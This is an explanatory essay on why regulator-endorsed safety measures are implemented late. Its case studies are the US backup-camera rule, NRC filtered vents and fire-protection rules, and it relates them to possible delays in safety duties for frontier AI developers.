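# Why safety measures that regulators endorse are carried out late: industry lobbying, nuclear and other histories, and frontier AI

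## From an endorsed safety measure to one in place

Implementation delay is the time between a formal endorsement of a safety measure and the day the measure is in place at the firms it covers. The endorsement may come from a regulator's staff, its governing body or a law. In nuclear power, railways, car making and workplace health, the delay has often lasted years and sometimes decades. People disagree about how much of the delay comes from industry lobbying and how much from slow procedure, technical difficulty or cost. Governments have begun to write testing, auditing and security duties for developers of advanced AI, and those duties could be delayed in the same ways. The American rule that put backup cameras in cars is a small example that went through every stage from early research to working equipment.

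### The US backup-camera rule

In a backover crash, a reversing vehicle hits someone outside it, often a small child the driver cannot see. Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to study the problem. NHTSA's *Vehicle Backover Avoidance Technology Study* (2006) concluded that cameras "may have the greatest potential" of the devices tested. The agency also cautioned against relying on its tests, because it did not yet know how rain and glare would affect the image or whether drivers would look at the screen and brake in time.

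Congress acted before that research was done. The *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* (2008), named after a two-year-old whose father had reversed over him, became law on 28 February 2008. It required the Secretary of Transportation to expand the area behind the vehicle that drivers must be able to see. This had to be done through a rulemaking, the process by which an agency proposes a binding rule, takes public comment and issues the final text. The Secretary had 12 months to start and 36 months to finish, and carmakers had to comply fully within 48 months of the final rule.

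NHTSA opened the process with an advance notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Rearview Mirrors* (2009), and published its proposed rule on 7 December 2010 (NHTSA, 2010). The trade magazine Work Truck reported that, under the proposal, 10% of new vehicles would have cameras by September 2012, 40% a year later and all of them by September 2014.

The final rule was due on 28 February 2011. Three days earlier, the Secretary told Congress he would miss that date, and he went on to set new deadlines of December 2011, February 2012, December 2012 and January 2015. Section 4 of the Act allowed this as long as he notified one committee in each chamber and gave reasons. His reasons included a public hearing, the volume of comments and further tests with more kinds of drivers and vehicles. Last, he wanted to study crashes of cars that already had cameras, and the search for them found two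 cases.

Meanwhile the draft was held up at the White House. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, records that the Department of Transportation sent it to the Office of Management and Budget in November 2011 and withdrew it 19 months later. An executive order sets a 90-day limit on reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of that office that checks draft rules, according to Public Citizen's *White House Agency That Scrutinizes Regulations Is Unfriendly to New Safeguards*. In September 2013 the group's lawyers sued on behalf of two parents and three safety organisations. Paltrow's 2015 Reuters investigation, *Small White House Office Puts The Brakes On Life-Saving Regulations*, reports that the court set a hearing for 1 April 2014 and that OIRA approved the rule on 31 March.

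NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), took legal effect on 6 June 2014 but required no cameras until May 2016. It applied to 10% of new vehicles from then, 40% from May 2017, and all of them from 1 May 2018.

NHTSA counted 210 backover deaths a year involving light vehicles and expected cameras to prevent 28 to 33% of them, or 58 to 69 a year, once every vehicle on the road had one, around 2054. Public Citizen's *Public Pays Price as Eight Key Food Safety, Financial, Worker Safety and Environmental Rules Held Up* cites the agency's earlier estimate of 95 to 112. Carmakers were already fitting cameras, and NHTSA projected that 73% of new vehicles would have them by 2018 even without the rule. That left 13 to 15 lives saved a year attributable to the rule, though the agency admitted that it could not tell how far the prospect of the rule had pushed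 carmakers towards that 73%. Annual costs of $546 million to $620 million exceeded the quantified benefits of $265 million to $396 million. NHTSA defended the rule partly on grounds it could not put a dollar value on, such as the age of the victims and the fact that the driver is often a parent.

Had the 2010 proposal's dates held, full compliance would have come three years and eight months sooner. Each model year in which 27% of vehicles lack cameras leads to 13 to 15 deaths over the life of those vehicles. By this estimate, the delay led to roughly fifty deaths, or more if a larger share of vehicles lacked cameras in the earlier years.

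### Where the clock starts and stops

A safety measure that regulators endorse passes through a recommendation, a proposal, a final rule, an effective date (when the rule becomes law), a compliance date (when firms must meet it) and, if anyone checks, verified installation. The length of the delay depends heavily on which two of these stages one measures between.

| Clock starts at | Time to final rule (31 March 2014) | Time to full compliance (1 May 2018) |
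|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's study, November 2006 | 7 years 4 months | 11 years 6 months |
| The Act, February 2008 | 6 years 1 month | 10 years 2 months |
| Proposed rule, December 2010 | 3 years 4 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Statutory deadline, February 2011 | 3 years 1 month | 7 years 2 months |
| Final rule, March 2014 | – | 4 years 1 month |

Depending on the starting point, critics of NHTSA can truthfully cite a delay of eleven and a half years, and defenders one of four. The 2006 study is a poor starting point because NHTSA was careful not to endorse anything in it. The Act is a better one, although it endorsed a wider field of view for drivers and allowed mirrors, sensors or cameras to provide it. The 2010 proposal was the first formal endorsement of cameras specifically.

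How long a measure took also differs from how late it was, because the law may allow some of that time. Of the ten years and two months after the Act, Congress had allowed seven, three for the rule and four for the phase-in. The measure was therefore a little over three years late, and all of that delay came before the final rule. The rulemaking was not extraordinarily slow by American standards. It took five years from advance notice to final text, and Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* reports an average of over four years for economically significant rules that begin with such a notice.

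The date a safety measure is in place is no clearer than the date it was endorsed. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator often learns of a failure only after the sale. In 2025 Toyota recalled 1.02 million vehicles whose camera image could freeze or go blank in reverse, and Ford had recalled 3.3 million over camera faults the month before, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota to Recall 1.02M US Vehicles Over Rear Camera Flaw* (2025). NHTSA had earlier fined Ford $165 million, in part for recalling defective cameras too slowly. Recalled vehicles can also remain unrepaired. In another Toyota camera recall, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 26V038* (2026) shows that 75,476 of 161,268 vehicles had been fixed by July 2026.

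The mandate seems to have worked on the whole. A conference abstract that the American Academy of Pediatrics publicised in *A Mandate for Backup Cameras in New Vehicles* (2025) associates it with 78% fewer backover deaths among small children. This is a correlation, and cameras had been spreading for years before 2018.

### Who can endorse and who can compel

Many of the bodies that can endorse a safety measure cannot impose it. Agency staff write studies and make recommendations, but these are not binding. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, also publish recommendations, which a regulator is free to refuse. Only those who head the agency can require the measure. At the Department of Transportation this is a single official, and at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it is a majority of the commissioners. They can issue a rule or, in some fields, an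 order, which binds named licence holders without a full rulemaking.

A legislature can also compel action, but how firmly depends on the drafting, and the Gulbransen Act's three requirements differed in strength. The Act required the Secretary to consider a rule on power windows that reverse when they meet an obstruction, but let him decline to issue one if he explained why in writing. It required him to issue a rule on rear visibility but let him postpone it. To prevent cars from rolling away, Congress set the requirement itself. Every automatic with a "park" position made for sale after 1 September 2010 had to require a foot on the brake before the driver could shift out of park. That duty needed no rulemaking, so there was no draft rule for the White House to delay. The comparison somewhat favors Congress, since a brake interlock can be specified in one sentence of law, whereas a camera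 standard needs a field of view, an image size and a response time.

The Act does not mention OIRA, which could not endorse or compel anything. But NHTSA needed OIRA's approval to turn its draft into a final rule, so OIRA could hold the measure up as effectively as if Congress had given it a veto.

### Lobbying in practice

When the Act passed, the president of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the trade group for most large carmakers, said the industry was "100 percent behind this legislation". In slides and letters to OIRA that Reuters reviewed, Paltrow found that the same group had complained about cost and argued that mirrors were enough.

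One of those presentations accompanied a meeting on 16 December 2011, weeks after the draft rule reached the White House. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *The Case for the Federal Rear Visibility Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2013), a brief by campaigners for the rule, describes it as a benefit-cost analysis concluding that cameras were not cost-effective and that ordinary cars, unlike sport utility vehicles, did not need them. Technical studies are useful to lobbyists because an agency has to answer them with more analysis, which takes time even if the study is poor. NHTSA ran further tests using the crash scenarios the industry had described, and cameras again did best. Lobbyists can also try to change the government's own research. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the American Trucking Associations pressed Transportation Department officials to alter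 an unpublished report on side guards for trucks.

Written comments on a proposed rule are the most open channel. Here they led NHTSA to drop a requirement on screen brightness and delay several others, including those on image size and response time, until the end of the phase-in. Some of these changes were sensible, since brightness alone does not ensure a usable picture.

Campaign donations can influence a regulator indirectly, since a donation may win the donor a hearing with a legislator, who can then press the regulator. Legislators pressed in both directions over cameras. Congressional Republicans were accusing President Obama of job-killing regulation in general, while Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, showed him photographs of dead children on Air Force One and asked him to get the rule moving. Parents and safety groups also lobbied hard, and there would have been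 no Act without them.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety blame the carmakers for much of the delay and point out that the White House withheld approval after the December meeting. The sequence is suggestive, but Jim Simons, who ran regulatory analysis at NHTSA, told Paltrow that OIRA's staff were hostile from the start and that his own cost-benefit analysis never came out in the rule's favour. A rule that fails the reviewers' standard test can stall without lobbying. OIRA rarely published its correspondence, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed to the delay. The Detroit News (2014) called a fifth postponement "a clear victory for automakers", but the carmakers' gain does not show that they caused it.

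### The default state

Carmakers gained from delay because of the default, meaning what the law lets a firm do until a regulator decides. They could go on selling cars without cameras until the rule required them, so each month without a decision put off a cost of $43 to $142 a vehicle. The default is the reverse for a company with a new medicine or an unbuilt reactor. It may not sell or build until a regulator approves, so each month of review costs it revenue and it will lobby for speed.

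The same firm can favour speed at one stage and delay at another. A utility wants its reactor licence quickly, but once it has the licence, it gains from slow decisions on backfits, the new safety requirements that a regulator imposes on plants already licensed. Delay does not benefit every firm in an industry equally. By 2015 Honda was fitting cameras to all its models, so delaying the rule that required them mostly helped its slower competitors.

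### Frontier AI and the five routes to delay

Developers of frontier models are mostly in the same position as carmakers, because they may train and release a model unless a specific rule stops them. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The main safety measures at issue are evaluations, independent audits and security requirements. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers and governments use evaluations to judge a model's risks. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its stated safety practices or the law. Security requirements protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. An evaluation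 has to be repeated for each new model, unlike a camera, which a factory fits once, so it is harder to establish that evaluations are "in place".

Five things can keep an endorsed measure from being in place on time. The body with the power to require it may refuse, as when commissioners vote down their staff's recommendation. Rulemaking may take years or decades. A court may grant a stay, suspending the rule while judges decide a lawsuit. A legislature may move the deadline, or let an agency move it. And a regulator may use enforcement discretion, choosing not to penalise a known breach, usually while the firm works towards compliance. Refusal can mean the measure is never adopted. Slow rulemaking, stays and moved deadlines delay it, while enforcement discretion leaves it legally required but not carried out. Slow rulemaking and moved deadlines delayed the camera rule, though the lawsuit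 over it seems to have sped it up.

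## Filtered vents: recommended by US nuclear staff, declined by commissioners

In November 2012 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, recommended ordering the owners of 31 reactors to put filters on their emergency vents. The five commissioners who head the agency instead ordered stronger vents without filters and sent the question of filters to a rulemaking. By June 2015 the staff no longer recommended filters either. Critics called the commissioners' vote a favour to the industry. Their criticism has some merit, but the staff's own figures weighed against filters from the start.

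### Why these reactors need vents

A containment is the sealed structure around a reactor, the last barrier if the core melts. The 31 reactors are boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. Both designs have a drywell, which surrounds the reactor vessel, and a wetwell, which holds a large pool of water. Steam that escapes from the reactor flows into the pool and condenses, so the designers could make the containment small. A Mark I is an eighth, and a Mark II a sixth, of the size of the containment around a pressurised-water reactor, the other main American type, according to a report cited in Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013).

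The small size becomes dangerous when cooling fails. Steam builds up, and the hot zirconium around the fuel reacts with it to make hydrogen, which adds to the pressure and can explode. NRC staff simulated a long power failure in which a steam-driven pump kept the core cool for about 18 hours. Drywell pressure passed 60 pounds per square inch at around 23 hours, and the drywell's lid began to leak less than three hours later.

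Operators can prevent this by opening a vent. Lowering the pressure also lets them add water with weaker pumps. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operators had lost the power that worked the vent valves and could not easily reach some of the valves to open them by hand. The NRC staff concluded that with better vents, the operators might have lowered the pressure sooner and limited or prevented core damage.

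Once the core has melted, an open vent also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent pipe traps most of it, including caesium-137, which, if released, settles on the ground and accounts for most of the long-term dose. Engineers rate a filter by its decontamination factor, the amount of material going in divided by the amount coming out, so a factor of 1,000 means a thousandth escapes. The wetwell's pool also traps some of the material when gas bubbles up through it. The amount depends on the water's temperature and the route the gas takes, and gas vented straight from the drywell bypasses the pool.

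### Vents without filters, 1989 to 2012

NRC's *Containment Performance* records that the NRC staff had a plan for the Mark I's weaknesses by December 1987. Under that plan, they recommended a better vent, a better way to lower the pressure in the reactor vessel, an alternative water supply for the vessel and the drywell sprays, and improved emergency procedures. The commissioners approved the vent and left the other measures to plant-by-plant studies. A 1989 NRC letter led owners of Mark I reactors to voluntarily install "hardened" vents, which have pipes strong enough to withstand the pressure.

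The staff did not recommend a hardened vent for Mark II reactors. They thought the consequences outside the plant would be unacceptable without an external filter.

After Fukushima the NRC stopped relying on voluntary action. On 12 March 2012, a year after the earthquake, it issued order EA-12-050, which required reliable hardened vents at all 31 reactors, including the Mark IIs. It could act quickly because an order needs no rulemaking. But these vents were for use before the core melted, and NRC (2013) acknowledged that the order had left open how to limit radioactive releases if operators vented after a melt. The commissioners had asked the staff to study filters alongside the vents, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2012) set a deadline of 30 November 2012 for their report.

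### The backfit rule

Under the backfit rule in force in 2012 and 2015, the NRC could impose a new requirement on a licensed plant in two main ways. If the commissioners found a measure necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, they could require it, and the law did not let them consider its cost. Otherwise, the measure had to increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. The agency has since been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order.

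The NRC required the March 2012 vents on the basis of adequate protection, as the guidance in NRC (2012) confirms. The commissioners disagreed about how widely to apply that basis. In December 2011, four of the five called it premature to treat every post-Fukushima upgrade as a matter of adequate protection, according to a critical list of votes from Senator Markey's office. When the NRC issued three orders in March 2012, Commissioner Kristine Svinicki rejected that basis for all of them, and the order on instruments for spent-fuel pools had to go ahead on other grounds.

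The staff assessed filters under the cost-justified route. In NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, an enclosure to the November 2012 paper, they explained that the agency had traditionally reserved the category of adequate protection for accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, some functions that prevent core damage, and emergency plans. A filter is useful only after the core has melted. The staff took no position on whether the commissioners could still have classified filters as adequate protection, which would have made their cost irrelevant.

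The NRC normally decides whether a safety increase is "substantial" by using two quantitative health objectives from a 1986 policy statement. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The agency conceded in its guidance that this screening test did not suit measures that only improve a containment. In 2012 senior managers decided that the safety increase from stronger vents and filters was substantial enough to proceed to a cost-benefit comparison.

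### The staff's recommendation and its arithmetic

The November 2012 paper, SECY-12-0157, gave the commissioners four options. They could leave the March order as it was. They could require vents that would still work after a core had melted, at about $2 million a reactor, or require those vents to have a filter, for about $15 million. Or they could set a performance standard and let each owner meet it with a combination of pools, sprays and filters. The staff recommended filters, partly because they expected an order to be the quickest and most certain course. Developing a performance standard would probably have added several years.

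The staff priced the benefits by multiplying the harm that a measure would avert in an average year by the years a reactor had left to run. For public health the formula was

benefit = (dose averted per year) × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

where the dose is the combined radiation exposure of everyone within 50 miles, in person-rem, and $2,000 is the value the NRC put on avoiding one person-rem. The discount rate r was 3% and the remaining life T was 25 years, which makes the last term about 17.6. A filter would avert an expected 8.2 person-rem a year, so its health benefit came to about $290,000 a reactor. That figure is small because the staff assumed one relevant core-damage accident per 50,000 years of reactor operation.

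| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter | With filter, accidents ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 | 190 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 | 4,300 |
| Total benefit | 777 | 1,339 | 13,390 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 | 16,127 |
| Net | −1,250 | −14,788 | −2,737 |

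The filter's costs were twelve times its benefits, and some of the people the staff consulted thought that $15 million was too low by a factor of two or three. Even with accidents ten times as frequent, the filter did not pay for itself. (The staff's slides for the commissioners used somewhat higher benefits, and there it just did.)

More pessimistic assumptions could close the gap between the filter's benefits and its cost. In one simulation, the pool and sprays caught little of the radioactive material, and the economic damage reached $33 billion. Averting that damage was worth $11.6 million a reactor at the original accident rate. If the NRC also doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000, as it was considering, the health benefit in such a case would rise to $5.6 million. Together, these benefits slightly exceed the filter's cost. The staff said only that revised assumptions could make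 the options "at least marginally cost-effective".

The recommendation therefore depended on factors the staff could not put a dollar value on. The main one was defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers rather than rely on one. An NRC study of one Mark I plant had found that if the core melted, the containment had about a 75% chance of failing. Filters would compensate for that weakness and for the limited knowledge of how a severe accident would unfold. They would also bring the United States into line with other countries. Of 44 boiling-water reactors abroad, 13 already had working filters, and another 25 were due to get them.

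The NRC estimated that boiling-water reactors, despite their weak containments, had about the same overall risk of a large release as other designs. They have more ways of getting water to the core, so the NRC considered their cores less likely to melt. The staff answered that a long blackout like the one at Fukushima would disable many of those cooling systems at once.

NHTSA also relied on unpriced benefits to justify backup cameras, but those benefits had a much smaller gap to cover than with filtered vents, since the cameras cost only about twice their measured benefits.

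### Water or filters

The industry put its case to the commissioners on 9 January 2013, in a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013). Maria Korsnick, the chief nuclear officer of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, argued that the staff had wrongly started by asking whether to add a filter, when the aim was to keep radioactive material off the land.

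She argued that a filter on the vent does little good if radioactive gas escapes another way. Molten fuel that burns through the reactor vessel falls to the drywell floor and, unless something cools it, can melt through the containment's steel liner. The gas then escapes through that hole and never reaches the vent. Water on the floor prevents this, and water sprayed into the drywell also washes radioactive particles out of the air.

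The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, had modelled combinations of cooling, venting and filtering. Without cooling, the containment failed even with a filter on the vent, although the filter helped for a while beforehand. With water, the decontamination factor approached 500 if the vent was left open and exceeded 1,000 if operators opened and closed it as needed. The higher figure was comparable to that of the filter designs that other countries required. Closing the vent between releases gave the sprays more time to work and kept out air that could form an explosive mixture with the hydrogen.

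On this basis the industry supported a performance standard. It also accepted stronger vents, and Korsnick said owners could put the whole package in place as quickly as they could install filters. She allowed for a filter at any plant whose own analysis showed it was needed. The Tennessee Valley Authority had already set aside space for a filter building at its Browns Ferry plant and hired vendors to study a dry filter.

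The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that reviews the NRC's work, also preferred the performance standard. NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2012) quotes its advice. The committee found that the cost-benefit analysis did not justify further measures, but it wanted some anyway because the analysis was uncertain and these containments were small. It called stronger vents essential and thought that filters might be one way to meet the standard. The commissioners therefore had conflicting expert advice, some of which supported the industry's preferred option.

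David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued for filters at the same meeting. The industry's plan needed people and equipment to do many things correctly during a disaster. Korsnick herself said operators would have to vent six to eight times in the first day. A filter behind a disc that bursts at a set pressure works without anyone opening a valve. The pool's filtering is also least reliable when it is most needed, because it weakens as the water heats up and when gas arrives by some routes after the fuel has left the vessel. Venting from the drywell bypasses the pool.

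Lochbaum also calculated that the staff's accident rate implied about a 1.4% chance that at least one of the 31 reactors would suffer core damage over the 25 years they had left on average. At the staff's higher rate, the chance was about 14%. He added that most Japanese reactors had survived the earthquake and tsunami but not the loss of public trust that followed, so one unfiltered release could put the whole American fleet at risk. In their calculations, the staff counted the loss of other reactors at the same site, but not the loss of reactors elsewhere.

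The critics also pointed out that the NRC's requirements were inconsistent. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* observes, the NRC requires filters for the gases that plants release in normal operation and in the accidents they are designed for, but the hardened vents bypass those filters. An operator may also hesitate to open an unfiltered vent when a town is downwind, and waiting makes the containment more likely to fail. The NRC staff agreed that a filter would make operators more willing to vent early.

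The two sides agreed on more than their argument suggests. The staff's own simulations showed that a reactor needed both venting and water on the drywell floor, and the staff had counted on an existing emergency water supply when they estimated the filter's benefits. The two sides still disagreed about whether water made a filter unnecessary and how much to trust operators to supply it.

### The decision of March 2013

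On 19 March 2013, the commissioners gave the staff 60 days to finish an order for vents that could withstand the heat, pressure and radiation from a melted core. They also started a rulemaking on ways to keep radioactive material in, which was to consider filters and the performance standard. Macfarlane (2013), the NRC's chairman, told members of Congress that the technical basis was due in one year, a proposed rule in two and a final rule in four.

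The agency did not say in its announcement how each commissioner voted. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), a press release from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, says that Macfarlane alone supported the staff's recommendation and that Commissioner William Ostendorff wanted to pursue filtering through a rulemaking. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear rejected the description of the vote as a delay and called it "a flat out denial of public safety".

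Cost-benefit analysis cannot fully explain the outcome. The stronger vents also failed the staff's cost-benefit test, by $1.25 million a reactor, but the commissioners still required them. These vents were much cheaper than filters, and both the industry and the advisory committee supported them. The commissioners were evidently willing to accept a small shortfall on a measure that nobody opposed.

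The new order, EA-13-109, issued on 6 June 2013, required owners first to strengthen the vents from the wetwell. In a later phase, they had to add a drywell vent that could survive a severe accident, or show that they would probably never need one.

Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission told the January meeting that his agency had made filtered venting a condition for restarting a refurbished reactor. A Canadian owner who delayed the filter therefore also delayed the restart. The NRC lacked this advantage because American owners could keep running their reactors while it deliberated.

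### Why the staff changed their minds

The technical basis took 27 months instead of 12. In June 2015 Mark Satorius, the NRC's most senior staff official, told the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (SECY-15-0085) that the staff no longer proposed to require filters (Satorius, 2015). He gave three technical reasons.

The staff now thought a long power failure was less likely to damage a core than they had in 2012, when they used a generic estimate from older studies. The new model followed individual accident sequences and included the portable pumps and generators that plants were acquiring under another post-Fukushima order. The staff also understood better what drove the risk and had tested how much human error would change it, so they thought the remaining uncertainty mattered less. They had also come to agree with the industry that water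 would prevent melted fuel from breaching the liner in a wide range of accidents and brought health benefits even without a filter, whereas a filter lost much of its value whenever the release went around it.

Filters now failed at the stage they had passed in 2012. The staff found that, even without a filter, the cancer risk to individuals was less than a tenth of the level set by the NRC's health objective. They found no risk of early deaths from radiation in any of the cases they analysed. Neither the cancer objective nor the early-death objective was exceeded even in a calculation where everyone sheltered at home, so evacuation could not fully explain the low risk. If the risk is already far below the threshold, no filter can reduce it enough to count as substantial under the test.

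However, the health objectives do not cover land, and keeping land habitable is much of the reason for having a filter. According to the same paper, filters would leave less land uninhabitable and fewer people in need of long-term protection. Most countries with such reactors were requiring filters because they reduced radioactive releases in a severe accident. The NRC multiplied that benefit by the low probability of such an accident, so the benefit it calculated was small.

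The staff's change of mind owed less to new technical findings than their three reasons imply. They described the projected releases and health effects as "quite similar" to those of 2012. A lower accident rate widened the gap between costs and benefits, but filters had already failed that comparison by a factor of twelve. The case for filters in 2012 had rested on factors that had no dollar value, and the staff now gave these less weight, citing, among other things, "recent Commission decisions". One of those decisions, on the economic consequences of accidents, came the day after the 2013 vote on filters, and another, from March 2015, was about the use of qualitative factors. The analysis may have persuaded the staff, or they may have learned which arguments the commissioners would accept; the paper is consistent with either explanation.

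### What the commissioners dropped in August 2015

The staff still proposed a rule that would write the requirements of EA-13-109 into the NRC's general regulations and also require owners to be able to pump water into the reactor vessel or drywell from outside the building. The extra cost would be minimal, because owners already planned to comply with the order by adding water. The final rule was by then due in December 2017, nine months later than the commissioners had originally asked.

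In August 2015 the commissioners told the staff to stop the rulemaking (Kearney 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*). They had then declined two staff recommendations on the subject, and the staff had already dropped filters from the second.

The NRC's staff endorsed filters from November 2012 until June 2015, but the commissioners never did, and the agency never adopted them. The NRC made the stronger vents a binding requirement within about six months of the staff paper. Water addition went ahead without a rule of its own. The order did not specifically require it, but it was part of the method that owners had chosen for complying.

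Water addition is also the better example of a long delay. The staff recommended an alternative water supply for Mark I reactors in the late 1980s, but the commissioners approved only the vent. Guidance from 2006 provided for a portable pump, but the NRC introduced that for large fires and explosions. A dedicated supply for severe accidents came only after Fukushima, about 25 years after the staff first proposed something similar. The industry itself came to prefer this measure.

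### Spent fuel: a measure the staff did not endorse

Another proposal after Fukushima was to move older used fuel sooner from plants' cooling pools into dry casks, which need no water. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and catch fire, and moving some of it out would leave less to burn. Scientists outside the NRC, including Edwin Lyman and Frank von Hippel, urged it to require this.

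In November 2013 the staff advised that further study was unlikely to support a requirement to move the fuel, and the commissioners agreed and took no further action. Satorius later compared the small benefit of filters to that of moving the fuel.

The outside scientists disputed how likely a pool fire was and how far from the plant the NRC should count the harm. The vent analysis similarly estimated public radiation doses only within 50 miles. Wind can carry caesium farther, so such a cut-off tends to understate the benefit of any measure that prevents a large release. But while the commissioners overruled their own staff on vents, the NRC never endorsed faster transfer at any level, so its absence is not an implementation delay, even if the critics are right about the risk.

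## Required but unfinished: reactor fire protection and Japan's tsunami defences

Unlike filtered vents, which the NRC never required, fire protection was compulsory from 1980, yet one plant still had changes to make more than forty years later. Japan's regulator asked utilities in 2006 to re-check whether their plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis, and the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had not finished when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

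### Browns Ferry and the 1980 rule

On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and kept operators from monitoring the reactor normally. Until then, nuclear plants had followed much the same fire rules as coal and oil plants, and the regulator had relied partly on insurers' ratings. These details come from *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

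A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so it has duplicate sets of pumps, valves and cables. If both sets of cables run through the same room, one fire can disable both. In November 1980 the NRC issued Appendix R, a rule for reactors that were operating before 1979. Owners could use a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours. Alternatively, they could protect one set with a one-hour barrier, or keep the two sets more than 20 feet apart with nothing flammable between them, if they also installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. The NRC wrote similar conditions into the licences of newer reactors.

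Owners of older plants had laid their cables before the rule existed, and the country's 104 reactors had 80 different designs. The NRC therefore granted exemptions to owners who could show that another arrangement was as safe. It had granted more than 900 by 2001. Some exemptions were for small departures from the rule. In 2008, one owner found two systems 17½ feet apart instead of the required 20, and the NRC took eight months to approve the exemption.

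An exemption makes the substitute lawful, so the 900 exemptions should not be counted as breaches. In the late 1990s the NRC examined 169 exemptions at 13 reactors and judged that only five might matter to risk, according to GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012). But the NRC said it could not extend that finding to the other 90 reactors then running.

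### Failed fire wraps and their substitutes

Many owners met the rule by wrapping cables in fire-resistant material. A common wrap, Thermo-Lag, had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed others in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and plant owners had accepted Thermo-Lag test results that turned out to be falsified.

The NRC's chairman promised Congress in 1993 that the agency would assess the other wraps too. That year it ran small-scale tests on several of them, including one called Hemyc. The NRC called Hemyc's results inconclusive, though its inspector general later described them as a failure. Large-scale testing began only in 2001, and Hemyc did not last the required hour. In 2006, 13 years after the first tests, the NRC told reactor owners who used Hemyc that they might be breaking the terms of their licences. In January 2008 the inspector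 general reported that Hemyc had never been certified by testing as a one-hour or three-hour barrier. Testing wraps in many configurations takes time, but much of the 13-year delay came from the NRC's reluctance to pursue the problem.

Owners whose wraps had failed often relied instead on what the NRC calls operator manual actions, in which a worker goes to a pump or valve and works it by hand because fire may have destroyed its cables. Appendix R does not list these actions as a way to comply, so an older plant needed an exemption to use them. When the NRC began regular fire inspections in 2000, inspectors found many manual actions that nobody had formally approved. Some owners told GAO that NRC officials had approved them verbally. NRC officials said some inspectors might not have cited plants because they thought the actions were safe. At one site, staff would have had to complete more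 than 20 such actions within 25 minutes of a fire.

Owners also posted fire watches, employees who guard or patrol an area with defective protection. These were meant to be temporary, but the NRC set no time limit for repairs, though it wanted them done promptly. One plant used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. Fire watches provide some protection, but an hourly patrol can miss a fire that starts just after it leaves, and NRC inspectors reported that some plants relied on hourly patrols too much.

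The NRC also did not keep a central record of exemptions, manual actions or long-running fire watches, so it is impossible to say how many reactors complied with the rule at any given time. In 2008, GAO asked the NRC to limit how long owners could use temporary measures. The NRC did not set a limit, but it began tracking measures that had lasted more than 18 months. GAO reported that the number of plant areas with such measures rose in the second half of 2011.

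### Where the industry pushed back

In March 2005 the NRC proposed to allow manual actions without individual exemptions, provided the area had detectors and automatic fire suppression. This compromise would have relaxed Appendix R, but the industry objected to the suppression requirement. Officials at one reactor said that this and other proposed rules could cost them as much as $12 million, and the industry expected to file many exemption requests anyway. The NRC withdrew the proposal a year later, partly because of these objections, according to GAO. That left the stricter rule in force, which many plants were already breaking, and the NRC gave owners until March 2009 to get exemptions or change their plants.

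A second dispute concerned short circuits. Fire can damage a cable so that a pump starts or a valve opens without a command. The NRC had approved plans that assumed only one such malfunction at a time. When plants identified problems with several malfunctions at once, the agency stopped penalising breaches in 1998 and suspended inspections of the circuits in 2000. The industry's own tests in 2001 showed that simultaneous malfunctions could be fairly likely in some fires.

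Industry officials replied that the tests represented the worst case and that the NRC was changing a position on which it had based licences. The second complaint was reasonable, since the NRC had approved those plans. But the NRC was also slow to resolve the dispute. It drafted a request for owners to review their circuits, then dropped it in 2006. It endorsed industry guidance in 2009 and set a deadline of November 2012. In a January 2012 survey, operators of seven plants said they expected to miss the deadline.

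### The 2004 alternative and the promise not to penalise

In 2004 the NRC offered owners a different way to comply, based on a National Fire Protection Association standard called NFPA 805. The owner models how fires could start and spread in each part of the plant and estimates how likely they are to damage the core, instead of applying the same distances and barrier ratings everywhere. The owner can then spend money on the highest-risk areas and leave low-risk rooms as they are. Some experts told GAO that this approach was harder to enforce, because inspectors have to judge whether a risk model is sound rather than measure a distance of 20 feet.

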